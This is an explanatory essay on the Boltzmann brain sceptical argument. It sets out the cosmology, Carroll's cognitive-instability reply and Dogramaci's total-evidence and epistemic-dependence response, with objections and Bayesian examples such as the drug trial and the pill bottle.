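# Dogramaci on whether your total evidence supports being a Boltzmann brain

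## The cosmological argument that you are probably a Boltzmann brain

A Boltzmann brain is a conscious brain that forms through a chance arrangement of particles, typically in otherwise empty space, and soon falls apart. Its apparent memories and perceptions are random, and it may seem to remember a childhood it never had. Some theories that cosmologists take seriously imply that, over the whole history of the universe, Boltzmann brains with experiences exactly like yours vastly outnumber ordinary people with those experiences. This seems to imply that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. Sinan Dogramaci's short philosophical paper *Does my total evidence support that I'm a Boltzmann Brain?* (2019) argues against that inference. Understanding the paper requires some of the physics and the rival answer of the physicist Sean Carroll.

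### Where the brains would come from

The idea goes back to the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who counted microscopic arrangements to explain why entropy (roughly, disorder) tends to rise. If W arrangements all look the same on the large scale, the entropy of that large-scale state is S = k log W, where k is a constant. Disordered states have far more arrangements than ordered ones, so particles moving at random nearly always drift towards disorder. Entropy can still drop by an amount ΔS, with a probability proportional to e^(−ΔS) in units where k is 1. This probability is tiny for any large drop but never zero, so even a large drop will happen given enough time.

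Boltzmann once suggested that the ordered world around us might itself be such a fluctuation, in an infinitely old universe that is otherwise at equilibrium. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, recounts an objection that Arthur Eddington raised in 1931. Small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones, so observers in such a universe should find themselves amid the least order compatible with their existence, and should not see galaxies. Andreas Albrecht and Lorenzo Sorbo later extended this reasoning to conclude that the observer requiring the smallest fluctuation is a lone brain. The name "Boltzmann brain" first appeared in their work, according to the philosopher of science John Norton in *You are not a Boltzmann Brain*.

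For most of the twentieth century this was a curiosity. Cosmologists expected the universe either to collapse long before a brain could form by chance or to expand until nothing remained to make one from. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy belonging to empty space. The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, includes one (Λ stands for the constant, CDM for cold dark matter). If this energy does stay fixed, the universe will approach de Sitter space, which is empty and expands forever. An observer there has a horizon, a distance beyond which no signal can ever reach them. In the 1970s Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that this horizon gives off heat much as a black hole does. Its temperature is about 10⁻³³ electronvolts, a minute fraction of a degree above absolute zero. Even this little heat is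 enough to make the distant future very similar to Boltzmann's eternal warm gas.

Carroll estimates how many brains such a universe would make. A working brain presumably needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons. Dividing their mass by the temperature gives the entropy that the surroundings must lose to produce them, about 10⁶⁶, so brains form at a rate of roughly e^(−10⁶⁶). The visible universe has a volume of about 10⁷⁸ cubic metres and is about 10¹⁸ seconds old. In a region of that size, over that length of time, the expected number of brains is 10⁹⁶ × e^(−10⁶⁶), which is effectively zero.

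Now suppose the same region lasts much longer. The de Sitter horizon has an entropy of about 10¹²², and a system with that entropy takes around e^(10¹²²) seconds to run through its possible states and return near its starting point. Over that time the number of brains is e^(10¹²² − 10⁶⁶), where subtracting 10⁶⁶ barely changes the exponent. Carroll puts the number of ordinary observers somewhere between 10¹¹, about the number of people who have ever lived, and a very generous 10¹²⁴. Both figures are negligible compared with e^(10¹²²). How large a brain must be and what exactly counts as conscious also make little difference. The comparison depends mainly on whether the brains form at all and on how long the universe lasts.

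Physicists dispute both. Kimberly Boddy, Carroll and Pollack argued that the final vacuum does not fluctuate in the required sense, because its quantum state is stationary, meaning it does not change with time. A particle detector placed there would register heat, but no detector is there, and the "fluctuations" of an undisturbed vacuum are a spread in what measurements would find, not events. A brain needs an actual process in which entropy falls, and a stationary state contains none. Carroll grants that this is controversial. On another reading of quantum mechanics, which he takes from Seth Lloyd, brains appear in almost any cosmology. And if the horizon's entropy limits the number of states available to the whole universe, as some approaches to quantum gravity suggest, the universe can never settle fully into the vacuum and fluctuations go on forever. Norton has more basic doubts. The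 theorem that guarantees such returns holds for a gas in a box, and nobody has shown that a cosmos with brains in it meets the theorem's conditions.

There is also the possibility that the vacuum does not last. Carroll (2013), in *The Higgs Boson vs. Boltzmann Brains*, announced a paper with Boddy on whether the Higgs field makes our present vacuum unstable. If it does, bubbles of a different vacuum would form and spread at nearly the speed of light, and they could end the present phase before any brains appear. The rate has to be high, about one bubble per visible-universe volume per age of the universe, because the space between bubbles keeps growing. (Even at that rate, Carroll reckons, the chance that a bubble reaches Earth in a given century is only one in a hundred million.)

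Recent observations cast some doubt on the eternal vacuum but don't rule it out. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a galaxy survey in Arizona, reported that its data, combined with other measurements, favour a dark energy that weakens over time, though not at the level physicists require for a discovery. If dark energy faded away entirely, it would leave no warm vacuum, but it would still leave one if it levelled off above zero. Marco Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, continues to treat ΛCDM as the best-fitting model but denies that its success justifies any forecast over such enormous times. He compares it to quantum field theory, which works very well within its range but breaks down at very short distances. So nobody can now assert that we live among Boltzmann brains, but the philosophical question remains of what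 you should believe if the evidence comes to favour that claim, or to the extent that it already does.

### From the cosmology to you

Philosophers put the question in terms of credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Most credences concern what the world is like, but self-locating beliefs concern who, where or when you are in it. Even if you knew the complete history of a universe, you might not know which of two people with identical experiences you are.

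In *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain* (2024), Dogramaci and Miriam Schoenfield give the clearest statement of the sceptical argument, which has two steps.

1. Ordinary scientific reasoning supports the view that we live in a Boltzmann-dominated universe, one in which most observers with experiences exactly like yours are Boltzmann brains.
2. In such a universe, you are probably a Boltzmann brain, because you should regard yourself as a random pick from the observers who share your experiences.

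If you are not a Boltzmann brain, you are an ordinary observer, someone who is not massively deceived about their surroundings. Step 1 is a claim about the world, and step 2 turns it into a self-locating belief. The argument is troubling even if you are uncertain about the cosmology. If your credence in a Boltzmann-dominated universe is 0.3, step 2 implies that your credence in being a Boltzmann brain should be nearly 0.3.

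This argument differs from the scepticism of Descartes, who imagined a demon feeding him false experiences. Descartes's sceptic needs only the possibility of such a demon, which one can grant while thinking it wildly unlikely. The Boltzmann sceptic offers physical grounds for thinking that huge numbers of minds actually are, or will be, deceived in this way. Dogramaci finds a comparable factual basis for only one traditional sceptical scenario, the worry that you are dreaming, since people really do dream. The new argument is weaker in another respect, because its main premise comes from empirical science and its conclusion implies that you may never have had access to the scientific evidence for that premise.

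An obvious reply is that your experience looks nothing like a product of chance. Norton gives the example of remembering that the sun rose on each of the past 365 days. A brain with randomly assembled memories would be equally likely to recall any of the 2³⁶⁵ possible patterns of days with and without a sunrise. Most fluctuated brains would be what Norton calls "batty brains", full of memories of irregular pasts.

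Most Boltzmann brains do have incoherent experiences, but this doesn't affect step 2, which compares only observers whose experiences match yours. As Dogramaci points out, most coherent streams of experience still belong to Boltzmann brains. Carroll's figures support this. Suppose that only one brain in e^(10⁵⁰) has experiences like yours, which is a vastly harsher discount than Norton's. The total then drops from e^(10¹²²) to e^(10¹²² − 10⁵⁰), so the exponent barely changes. The analogy with dreaming fails here because real dreams are mostly muddled, and nobody has evidence of a vast surplus of perfectly lucid, orderly ones.

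Waiting to see whether you dissolve does not help either. Carroll imagines a scientist who points a radio telescope at the sky, detects the afterglow of the Big Bang, and detects it again a second later. A chance fluctuation should have dissolved by then. But in a universe with enough fluctuations, nearly all the observers who seem to remember just making this check are themselves fluctuations, and the memory is part of the fluctuation.

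### Carroll's answer, and where he got it

Carroll accepts that in such a universe you should expect to be a fluctuation, but he rejects step 1. Physicists usually reject it by arguing that in a Boltzmann-dominated universe I would be a Boltzmann brain, that I am not one, and that the universe is therefore of some other kind. Carroll doesn't rely on this argument because he thinks nobody has the evidence to show that they are not a Boltzmann brain, as the scientist at the telescope discovered.

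In his own argument, you conclude from astronomy and physics that you live in a Boltzmann-dominated universe, and you infer that you are probably a fluctuation. If so, your knowledge of astronomy and physics, including every paper you recall reading, probably fluctuated into your head too and has no connection with any real measurement. You then have no reason to trust the physics that led you to the conclusion. Carroll calls such a belief cognitively unstable because once you accept it, you lose the grounds for accepting it. Adam Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, compares the believer to someone who reads 8:17 on a clock, learns that the clock is broken and shows times at random, but remains confident that it is 8:17.

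None of this shows that the theory is false, and Carroll does not pretend that it does. You might really be a fluctuation. Worse, no observation could count noticeably against it, since you might have fluctuated into existence seeming to remember the observation. What he proposes concerns prior credence, the credence a theory deserves before the evidence comes in. By Bayes's theorem, your credence in a theory T after seeing data D is

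P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D).

If the prior P(T) is zero, the result is zero whatever the data are. Carroll sets the prior of cognitively unstable cosmologies to zero, "or at least very close to it". He thinks it is unreasonable to give much credence to a possibility if, were it true, we would have no right to give much credence to anything. He accepts that his grounds are partly pragmatic. If ΛCDM turns out to imply a Boltzmann-dominated universe, he thinks cosmologists should modify it or find a better theory. He also refuses to keep the cosmology and simply assume that he is one of its ordinary observers, for reasons concerning which observers we may take ourselves to be.

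Carroll credits the idea to the philosopher of physics David Albert. In an early blog post, *What we know, and don't, and why*, he describes learning it from Albert at a conference. The problem there concerns the past. The basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so the statistical reasoning that predicts higher entropy tomorrow also implies that entropy was higher yesterday. In *Time and Chance* (2000), Albert describes what this would mean. The half-melted ice in his glass would have been more melted five minutes ago, the photograph of him at the age of five would have assembled itself from drifting scraps of paper and emulsion, and Napoleon would never have existed. But anyone who believes this can no longer trust the records of the experiments that support the laws of motion. Albert therefore adds an assumption, the Past Hypothesis, that the universe began in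 a state of very low entropy. Given that assumption, the photograph is good evidence of what it shows.

Albert's remedy of assuming a low-entropy beginning does not solve the Boltzmann brain problem, because ΛCDM already has a low-entropy Big Bang and the problem comes from the endless time afterwards. Ron Avni (2022), in *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle*, uses the example of photographs. A low-entropy beginning raises the chance that a given photograph came from a camera, but that chance can still be negligible if randomly formed copies vastly outnumber real ones over the whole of history. Carroll therefore has to give up an entire cosmology, whereas Albert only had to add a hypothesis about its start. Even that hypothesis may be hard to defend. Dogramaci (2026), in *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, argues that we cannot give a principled justification for the Past Hypothesis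 without inviting scepticism about the future.

David Chalmers made a suggestion like Carroll's in a footnote to a 2018 article on scepticism. Dogramaci thinks both men hold that instability is enough to explain why you should reject the idea that you are a Boltzmann brain.

### Is instability a reason to reject a hypothesis?

Matthew Kotzen argues that a hypothesis's instability is not "all by itself" a reason to give it a very low credence. His example, as Maggiani reports it, is the hypothesis that some group manipulates all of your evidence, including any evidence about the manipulation. You could never have good evidence-based reasons to believe this, because the group would have produced whatever seemed to support it. That makes the hypothesis as unstable as Carroll's cosmologies. Yet if it is reasonable on independent grounds and would explain what you observe, it may deserve a credence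 well above "very low".

This seems right, and it identifies the weak point in Carroll's proposal. A prior is supposed to reflect how simple and plausible a theory is before you consider the evidence, while instability concerns what happens to your evidence once you accept the theory. Carroll needs a further reason why instability should lower the prior. His pragmatic reason gives cosmologists grounds to work on other theories, but it is hard to see how it makes the unstable theory less likely to be true.

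Avni questions how close "very close to" zero must be. If the prior is 10⁻²⁰, then evidence that favours the theory by a factor of 10²⁵ will overwhelm it, and the puzzle returns for anyone who has such evidence. If no evidence could be strong enough, then Boltzmann-dominated cosmologies are treated unlike any other scientific hypothesis. Avni calls this a radical revision of scientific method, and one that is hard to confine to these cosmologies. The claim that the universe will expand indefinitely is not unstable in itself, and astronomers could confirm it in the normal way. By ordinary standards, that would support a universe full of Boltzmann brains, but Carroll's rule would keep credence in such a universe at zero.

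Maggiani also relays a stranger objection from Elga. Carroll's rule arguably covers any hypothesis on which deceived observers outnumber accurate ones, whether the deceived observers are floating brains or simulated people. Suppose humanity builds a machine that will create an enormous population of deceived simulated people if its sensors detect a nuclear war, and none otherwise. The rule then gives a near-zero prior to the future in which the war occurs. It follows that either building the machine protects us from nuclear war or something will mysteriously prevent us from building it, and neither is credible.

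Dogramaci agrees with Kotzen that instability does not suffice to answer the sceptic. He lets the cosmology stand and rejects step 2.

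## The drug trial and Dogramaci's appeal to total evidence

Step 2 of the sceptical argument is a statistical inference, which has the form "most Fs are Gs, this is an F, so this is probably a G". Extra information can easily overturn such an inference. Suppose 900 of a company's 1,000 employees work in the warehouse. You meet an employee called Ana, and your credence that she works in the warehouse is 0.9. Then you notice a law degree on her wall. Of the 20 employees with law degrees, 19 work in the office, so your credence should fall to 0.05. Most employees still work in the warehouse, but you now know something more specific about Ana.

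The degree is an example of a further property, H. If this F is also an H, and most things that are both F and H are not Gs, you should not infer that this F is a G. Dogramaci treats this as an instance of the Principle of Total Evidence, the rule that a rational belief must be based on all of one's evidence.

In the Boltzmann case, F is having experiences exactly like yours, G is being a Boltzmann brain, and H is having an ordinary human body and living on a planet that has circled the sun for billions of years. In a Boltzmann-dominated universe, most Fs are Gs. But Dogramaci points out that you have never observed a Boltzmann brain. You believe in them because of a large body of astronomy and physics, and according to that same science, H is also true of you. Minds with your experiences that live on such a planet are not Boltzmann brains, so on your total evidence you should not infer that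 you are one.

Dogramaci assumes that something other than this argument answers Descartes's sceptic, who relies on the bare possibility of deception. He asks only whether learning that deceived minds actually exist makes the sceptical problem worse.

### The drug trial

This reply may seem too easy, and Dogramaci tests it on a case where he thinks the sceptical inference is correct. You knowingly take part in an experiment in which 90 per cent of the subjects get a drug that makes them hallucinate an apple on a table. The other 10 per cent get a placebo. You seem to see an apple on a table. Dogramaci accepts that you must conclude you are probably hallucinating, even if you are in the placebo group and looking at a real apple.

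Yet the same reply seems available in the drug trial. Let an F be a subject who seems to see an apple, a G one who is hallucinating, and an H one who really sees an apple. No F who is also an H is a G. If you could count the apple as part of your evidence, you could conclude that you got the placebo. Dogramaci agrees that you may not reason like this, so he has to explain why your evidence can include the Earth but not the apple.

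Dogramaci shows that the order of events can't explain why the two cases differ. You believed you lived on Earth long before you heard of Boltzmann brains, whereas in the trial the doubt was there from the start. But suppose you see the apple first, and know that it is there, and only later learn that you have been in the trial all along. You then lose the right to rely on the apple. The order now matches the Boltzmann case, but he still thinks the two cases call for different conclusions.

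Dogramaci argues that the two cases differ in epistemic dependence, the relation of a belief to the other beliefs that justify it. Your belief that you are in a drug trial might rest on a consent form and a talk with the experimenters, but not on the apple. You can therefore remove the apple from your evidence and still have every reason to think that you are probably hallucinating. The belief that you are a Boltzmann brain, by contrast, would rest entirely on the science that predicts such brains. Without that science, you have nothing from which to infer that you are one. Dogramaci concludes that the science must stay in your total evidence, along with the fact that you live on Earth.

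Avni challenges this contrast with a chain of cases. In the first, scientists will connect the brains of 90 per cent of people, at some age you have not yet reached, to a simulation that provides the same experiences they would have had anyway. Your credence that this will happen to you should be 0.9. In the second, you have already passed that age, and your credence that it has happened to you should still be 0.9. In the third, the age is zero, so 90 per cent of people have been connected since birth. The last case replaces the simulation with chance fluctuations and makes the deceived majority much larger. Each step looks harmless, and Avni asks for a principled reason to stop before the last one, while admitting that there may be one.

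Epistemic dependence might distinguish Avni's vat case from the Boltzmann brain case. Avni's simulation reproduces what you would have experienced outside it, so even someone who has been in a vat since birth can receive accurate news about the vats and conclude from it that they are probably in one. A Boltzmann brain has no source of news, so Dogramaci can accept every step but the last. The strange result is that you must accept that you are probably deceived when the deception would leave your evidence for it intact, but you may keep your ordinary beliefs when the deception would be total.

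### How this differs from Carroll's argument

Carroll and Dogramaci both start from the claim that believing you are a Boltzmann brain would undermine your grounds for believing it. Carroll takes this instability as a reason to give Boltzmann-dominated cosmologies almost no prior credence. Dogramaci uses it only to explain why your evidence still includes ordinary science but not the apple. That evidence then makes it improbable that you are a Boltzmann brain. He lets the cosmology have whatever credence the data support, so he can appeal to instability and still agree with Kotzen.

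In their later paper, Dogramaci and Schoenfield acknowledge "compelling critiques" of the instability idea and offer what they regard as a simpler argument against step 2 that does not use that idea.

### The brains have the same evidence

A Boltzmann brain with your experiences also seems to remember lessons about the solar system and articles about cosmology. It could go through Dogramaci's argument word for word and conclude that it lives on Earth. Why should you trust the argument when it misleads nearly everyone who could use it?

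Dogramaci grants that you and the brains have the same evidence. He concludes that you should all believe you are ordinary observers: "I will be right, they will be wrong, and we'll all be rational." He thinks that if you object that this evidence is almost always misleading, you are making another statistical inference of the same kind. You are inferring that you are probably misled by your total evidence because most people who have it are. He replies that your total evidence includes the fact that you are on Earth, and people on Earth are not misled. He admits that his conclusion is still "viscerally disturbing".

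This reply fails without the argument from dependence. If all the subjects in the drug trial who seem to see an apple conclude that it is real, at least 90 per cent of them are wrong, and Dogramaci says they are irrational. Yet he says that all the minds with your experiences are rational to conclude that they live on Earth, even though a far larger share of them are wrong. The error rate therefore can't explain why he treats the two groups differently.

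He could have avoided the objection by denying that the brains share your evidence. Timothy Williamson holds that your evidence is what you know. You know that you have hands and a brain floating in space does not, so your evidence differs from the brain's even though your experiences feel the same. Views like this are called externalist because they allow your evidence to depend on things outside your mind. Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, notes that an externalist has little reason to accept step 2, since there is little pressure to divide your credence equally among situations in which your evidence differs.

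Dogramaci instead concedes to the internalist that evidence can consist of whatever experience represents as true, including falsehoods, so that a Boltzmann brain has the same evidence as you. This makes his task harder, but it lets him answer the sceptic on the sceptic's own terms.

Even if externalism protects your knowledge of your surroundings, it may not protect your knowledge of cosmology or the distant past. Maggiani points out that a universe full of Boltzmann brains would also contain larger fluctuations, up to whole solar systems and galaxies. People in a solar system that formed by chance would handle real apples and sit on real chairs, and an externalist could say that they know about both, but they would still be wrong about the Big Bang.

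Saad, in *Lessons from the Void*, applies externalism to consciousness itself. He proposes that a Boltzmann brain can match your brain in every internal physical respect yet have no experiences. Such a brain would not be an F, so it would no longer be true that most Fs are Gs. To cover the larger fluctuations too, Saad sketches a theory on which each person's experiences depend directly on the state of the entire universe. Dogramaci needs nothing so radical, provided he can show that you may keep relying on H.

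### When should you set evidence aside?

Philosophers who study disagreement face a similar problem. Suppose you and an equally capable colleague examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, and you know that in such cases you are right about half the time. This is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well you are handling your other evidence. According to the "equal weight" view, you should set aside, or "bracket," the original evidence and give your conclusion a credence of about one half. Thomas Kelly objects that this violates the Principle of Total Evidence by throwing away good evidence. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that you can keep a belief based on your original evidence even when you have higher-order evidence that the original evidence is misleading.

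Dogramaci's position resembles theirs, but he does not commit himself to either. He allows that you may have to bracket evidence when you have reason to think your own reasoning with it is unreliable, and he cites the drug trial as an example. He argues that Boltzmann brains give you no such reason, because they are other minds, and the fact that they go wrong with your evidence does not show that you do. David Christensen has looked for a general principle for when such doubts require bracketing, and he accepts that nobody has conclusively found one. Dogramaci does not supply one either, and claims only to have given a sufficient reason not to bracket ordinary science in this one case.

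However, the appeal to "other minds" adds little. The drugged subjects in the trial could also be other people, whose hallucinations have nothing to do with you, but they matter because you can't tell whether you are one of them. You can dismiss the Boltzmann brains as other minds only if you are already entitled to believe that you live on Earth.

### What is H?

When you saw the degree on Ana's wall, you had no reason to doubt that it was genuine. Now suppose that every warehouse worker without a law degree owns a forged one that you can't tell from the real thing. Then 919 employees have what looks like a law degree, and 900 of them work in the warehouse, so your credence that Ana works there should rise to about 0.98. The inference fails if H is "has a law degree", but not if H is "has what looks like a law degree".

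The same choice arises for Boltzmann brains. If H is "seems to be on Earth", then every F is an H, because the Fs are by definition the minds whose experiences match yours. Most FHs are then Boltzmann brains, and the sceptic's inference works. If H is "is on Earth", the FHs are ordinary observers, but you must be entitled to count yourself among them. In the drug trial, the choice is between "really sees an apple" and "seems to see an apple", and Dogramaci allows you only the second.

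H has to cover the wider world, including its history, and not just your immediate surroundings. Dogramaci and Schoenfield observe in a footnote that, in a Boltzmann-dominated universe, even most observers with a real desk and computer in front of them are Boltzmann brains, deceived about everything further away.

Dogramaci's view of evidence does not remove the difficulty either. On that view, your evidence can include the proposition that you are on Earth, not merely that you seem to be. But the Boltzmann brains also have this proposition in their evidence, and in their case it is false, so having it does not distinguish you from them. Dogramaci needs to show that you may still rely on it after you learn about them, and his only argument for that is the argument from dependence.

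### Does dependence keep you on Earth?

The sceptic is like a lawyer who relies on a witness for one claim and ignores the same witness on another.

In the drug trial, you can accept one claim and drop the other because you learned about the trial and the apple separately. But the prediction of Boltzmann brains and the fact that you live on Earth belong to a single body of science. Whether you keep or discard all of it, you never conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain, because keeping it means accepting that you live on Earth and discarding it leaves you no reason to believe in Boltzmann brains.

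But this does not show that you should keep the science, as Elga argues against Dogramaci in a 2024 draft. Elga accepts that it would be unreasonable to become confident that you are a Boltzmann brain on the basis of theories that this belief would require you to reject. He denies that you may therefore go on trusting ordinary science. You might instead conclude that something is badly wrong with your evidence, without knowing what. Perhaps you are in a simulation, or the victim of a conspiracy, or contemporary science is entirely on the wrong track. Elga finds this conclusion almost as crazy as the one Dogramaci wants to avoid, but the argument from dependence does not rule it out.

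Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, adapts Dogramaci's argument to prove a narrower conclusion. Only your belief that human scientists have reported models that predict Boltzmann brains could require you to believe that you are probably one. But if you were required to believe that, you would also be required to give up your belief about the scientists. You can't be required both to hold a belief and to give it up, so you are not required to believe that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. This shows that at least one step of the sceptical argument is mistaken, but it doesn't show which one. Carroll could use the same reasoning against step 1.

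Suppose you pick up a newspaper in a city whose press you know nothing about. It reports that forgers have distributed so many fake editions with invented stories that only one copy in a thousand is genuine. You can't conclude from this article alone that your copy is a forgery, because a forged article would be no evidence of forgers. If dependence worked as Dogramaci suggests, you would have to keep the paper's contents in your evidence, including the words "genuine edition" on the front page. Yet you should surely trust the paper less than you did before reading the article.

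Dogramaci could reply that you can't put down everything you have learned about the world the way you can put down a newspaper and consult other sources. This difference matters in Elga's account of bracketing, which uses a case from Frank Arntzenius in which two routes lead to Shangri-La. Travellers who arrive by route A lose their memory of it at the gate and gain a false memory of route B. A traveller tosses a fair coin to choose her route, takes route B, and correctly remembers doing so. Once inside, she should have a credence of only 0.5 that she took route B, since she would have the same memory either way. But she should still trust her memory of the song she sang on the journey, which the gate does not affect. So she has to keep her present opinions and remove only her trust in her memory of the route, rather than return to the opinions she held before setting out.

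Elga's rule is to reason from the fact that you have the suspect memory, not from what you seem to remember. If the gate altered the memories of only 30 per cent of those who came by route A, the traveller's credence in having taken route B should be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.77. The rule also gives the right answer in the drug trial. In the Boltzmann case, though, you would have to set aside almost all your memories and your whole picture of the world, then ask how likely you are to live on Earth given only that you have these experiences. Elga doubts that this question has a definite answer. Asked what his rule implies here, he writes, "I have no idea, and maybe nothing."

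Dogramaci can still fall back on his assumption that traditional scepticism has an answer. If you are entitled to believe that you live on Earth before you hear any cosmology, the sceptic has to show that the news about Boltzmann brains takes this entitlement away. That is a reasonable demand, but his argument then rests mainly on the starting entitlement, and on the claim that the number of Boltzmann brains does not disturb it, rather than on dependence. Elga seems to read Dogramaci this way in his 2025 paper, where he leaves out the long criticism and counts Dogramaci among those who deny that you should be indifferent between being one observer with your evidence and being another.

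## The pill bottle and the Bayesian analyses

Carroll and Dogramaci both appeal to the instability of believing that you are a Boltzmann brain. Elga tests whether such beliefs really are unstable, using a case about a pill bottle. His analysis, like most of the later debate, uses Bayes's theorem in a form that compares two hypotheses, A and B, directly:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)].

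The left side gives the posterior odds, the odds of A against B given the evidence E. You get them by multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Suppose you think the odds are 1:9 that a friend is abroad, and an unanswered call is three times as likely if she is abroad as if she isn't. When she doesn't answer, the odds become 3:9, a probability of one quarter. Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so evidence can be extremely improbable on both hypotheses and still strongly favour one.

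### Three versions of the pill bottle

Suppose you swallow a pill from a bottle that you are fairly sure contains aspirin. You then read the label, which seems to describe Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions in place of the real text on pill bottles. Should you conclude that you took Labelscramble? If you believe you did, you can't trust what you read, and the label was your only reason for the belief. If you believe you didn't, you have no reason to doubt your eyes, so you should trust the label and conclude that you did. Neither belief seems stable. Elga replies that the right answer depends on what you thought possible before you looked at the label, and that this answer is stable in every version of the case he considers.

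In version 1, you are certain beforehand that Labelscramble is the only hallucinogen around, that the label is accurate, and that your eyesight is perfect unless you take a hallucinogen. You could then have this visual impression only if you had taken Labelscramble, so your credence that you took it should be 1. You conclude that you can't reliably read labels but happen to have read this one correctly. You reach this odd-sounding conclusion by reasoning from the fact that you seem to see those words, not by trusting the label.

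In version 2, you start with a little credence in each of many "fishy" hypotheses that would be about equally likely to produce what you see. Perhaps the bottle contains some other hallucinogen, or has the wrong label, or your eyes are failing. Suppose there are 100 of these hypotheses, each with a prior of 0.01 per cent, for a total of 1 per cent. Suppose also that your chance of seeing this label is one in a thousand under each of them and one in a billion if nothing is wrong. The prior odds that something is wrong are 1:99 and the likelihood ratio is a million, so the posterior odds are about 10,000 to 1, and you should be 99.99 per cent sure that something is wrong. But because the label is equally likely under each of the hundred hypotheses, each ends up just under 1 per cent, including the hypothesis that you took Labelscramble. You can therefore doubt that you took it without trusting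 your eyes or the bottle.

Version 3 adds details about how the label might have arisen. If someone labelled the bottles at random, each would carry the label of a real drug, so with 20,000 drugs this label would appear one time in 20,000. Labelscramble, however, makes you see 100 random characters, which are nearly always gibberish. With an alphabet of 27 characters, it would produce any particular text about one time in 10¹⁴³. Seeing a readable description of Labelscramble is therefore almost conclusive evidence that you did not take it, although something is still wrong.

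Dogramaci argues from epistemic dependence that you can't discard ordinary science and still infer that you are a Boltzmann brain. Version 1 challenges this argument because the label seems to be your only basis for thinking that you took Labelscramble, yet you can stop trusting the label and keep the conclusion. Similarly, you could treat your many apparent memories of cosmology as evidence without assuming that they are accurate. If a Boltzmann brain were far more likely than anyone else to have such memories, they would give you a reason to think that you were one, even after you discarded the science.

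Dogramaci could point out that you have much less left to reason from in the Boltzmann case. Your knowledge of which drugs are around doesn't depend on reading the label, but if you discovered that you were a Boltzmann brain, you would lose almost everything you have learned and have only your prior probabilities. Still, if those are definite enough to support any conclusion, dependence alone can't prevent them from supporting the conclusion that you are a Boltzmann brain. Elga doesn't think they support it. He calls the assumptions needed to make the Boltzmann case resemble version 1 "tremendously implausible", because they require your experiences to be much more likely if you are a Boltzmann brain than on any rival hypothesis.

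### Evidence for the brains but not for being one

Dogramaci and Schoenfield base their answer entirely on the likelihoods. They assume that, before you learned any cosmology, you were entitled to be highly confident that you were an ordinary observer. They also grant the sceptic that your total evidence strongly supports a Boltzmann-dominated universe. They then ask how the same evidence affects the odds that you are a Boltzmann brain.

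Suppose the odds that you are a Boltzmann brain start at 1:100, which Dogramaci and Schoenfield consider far too high. Your evidence would have to be ten times as probable for a Boltzmann brain as for an ordinary observer to raise the odds to 1:10, or about 9 per cent, and over 100 times as probable to make it more likely than not that you are a Boltzmann brain. They argue that your evidence is in fact less probable for a Boltzmann brain than for an ordinary observer.

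Ordinary observers must have fairly coherent experiences, because their experiences have to match a real environment. They could still have so many different experiences that the chance of having exactly yours is tiny. But a Boltzmann brain could have any of these experiences or any nightmarish jumble, and there is no reason to think the orderly ones are more likely, so your exact experiences are even less probable for a Boltzmann brain. If ordinary observers could have any of a million experiences and Boltzmann brains any of a billion, with each equally likely, the likelihood ratio would be 1/1,000. Prior odds of 1:100 that you are a Boltzmann brain would then fall to 1:100,000.

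This calculation treats your evidence as a description of what your experience is like. Some philosophers hold instead that your evidence is what your experience represents, such as that there is an apple in front of you. Dogramaci and Schoenfield think this makes the sceptic's position worse, since a Boltzmann brain almost certainly has nothing in front of it but empty space. Their argument requires the evidence to be about your own surroundings, because the fact that an apple exists somewhere might be quite probable in a universe that produces random objects for ever.

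They borrow an example from Pittard to show that evidence has this personal content. An urn holds three marbles, at least one red and at least one blue, and you know that other people have drawn both colours from it. You draw a red marble. If you began with a credence of 1/2 that most of the marbles are red, it should now be 2/3. But you already knew that the urn held a red marble and that someone had drawn one, so your new evidence must be that you drew one yourself.

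Dogramaci and Schoenfield argue that evidence for a Boltzmann-dominated universe need not be evidence that you are a Boltzmann brain. The evidence makes such a universe more probable, and living in such a universe makes it more probable that you are one of the brains, but confirmation, in the sense of raising a probability, is not transitive. On a roulette wheel, for example, learning that the ball landed on 1 or 2 makes it more likely that it landed on 2 or 3, and learning that it landed on 2 or 3 makes it more likely that it landed on 3 or 4. Yet learning that it landed on 1 or 2 rules out both 3 and 4.

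The roulette example shows that the inference is invalid. But step 2 of the sceptical argument ties your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain closely to your credence in a Boltzmann-dominated universe, which is a stronger claim than that one thing raises the probability of another. If the likelihood argument shows that your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should be tiny, you have to give up either step 2 or the claim that the cosmology is strongly supported.

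Dogramaci and Schoenfield reject step 2, and with it Center Indifference, the principle that, within one world, you should give equal credence to being each observer whose situation fits your evidence. The physicist Don Page instead rejects the cosmology. In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (2017), he argues that Carroll's conclusion can be reached without Carroll's additional rule about instability, because ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to make theories dominated by Boltzmann brains very improbable.

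Elga shows how this works if you accept a principle of indifference. You then have to compare being a human in a small universe with being a Boltzmann brain in a large one. Humans in a small universe would rarely find evidence that it is large, but a randomly formed brain would have orderly experiences like yours far more rarely. As in version 3 of the pill bottle, the more random source is the worse explanation. Unless being a Boltzmann brain in a large universe had an enormously higher prior, you should conclude that the universe is small, even though your astronomical evidence seems to show that it is large.

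Maggiani points out that this comparison of cosmologies depends on a disputed rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption, on which you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers that exist. On this rule, a universe full of confused brains makes your orderly experiences improbable. A rival rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, favours theories in proportion to how many observers with evidence like yours they imply, so it massively favours Boltzmann brains. On that rule, a medieval peasant looking at an oddly shaped cloud would already have overwhelming evidence for Boltzmann brains. Maggiani sets this second rule aside because its sceptical consequences have so little to do with cosmology.

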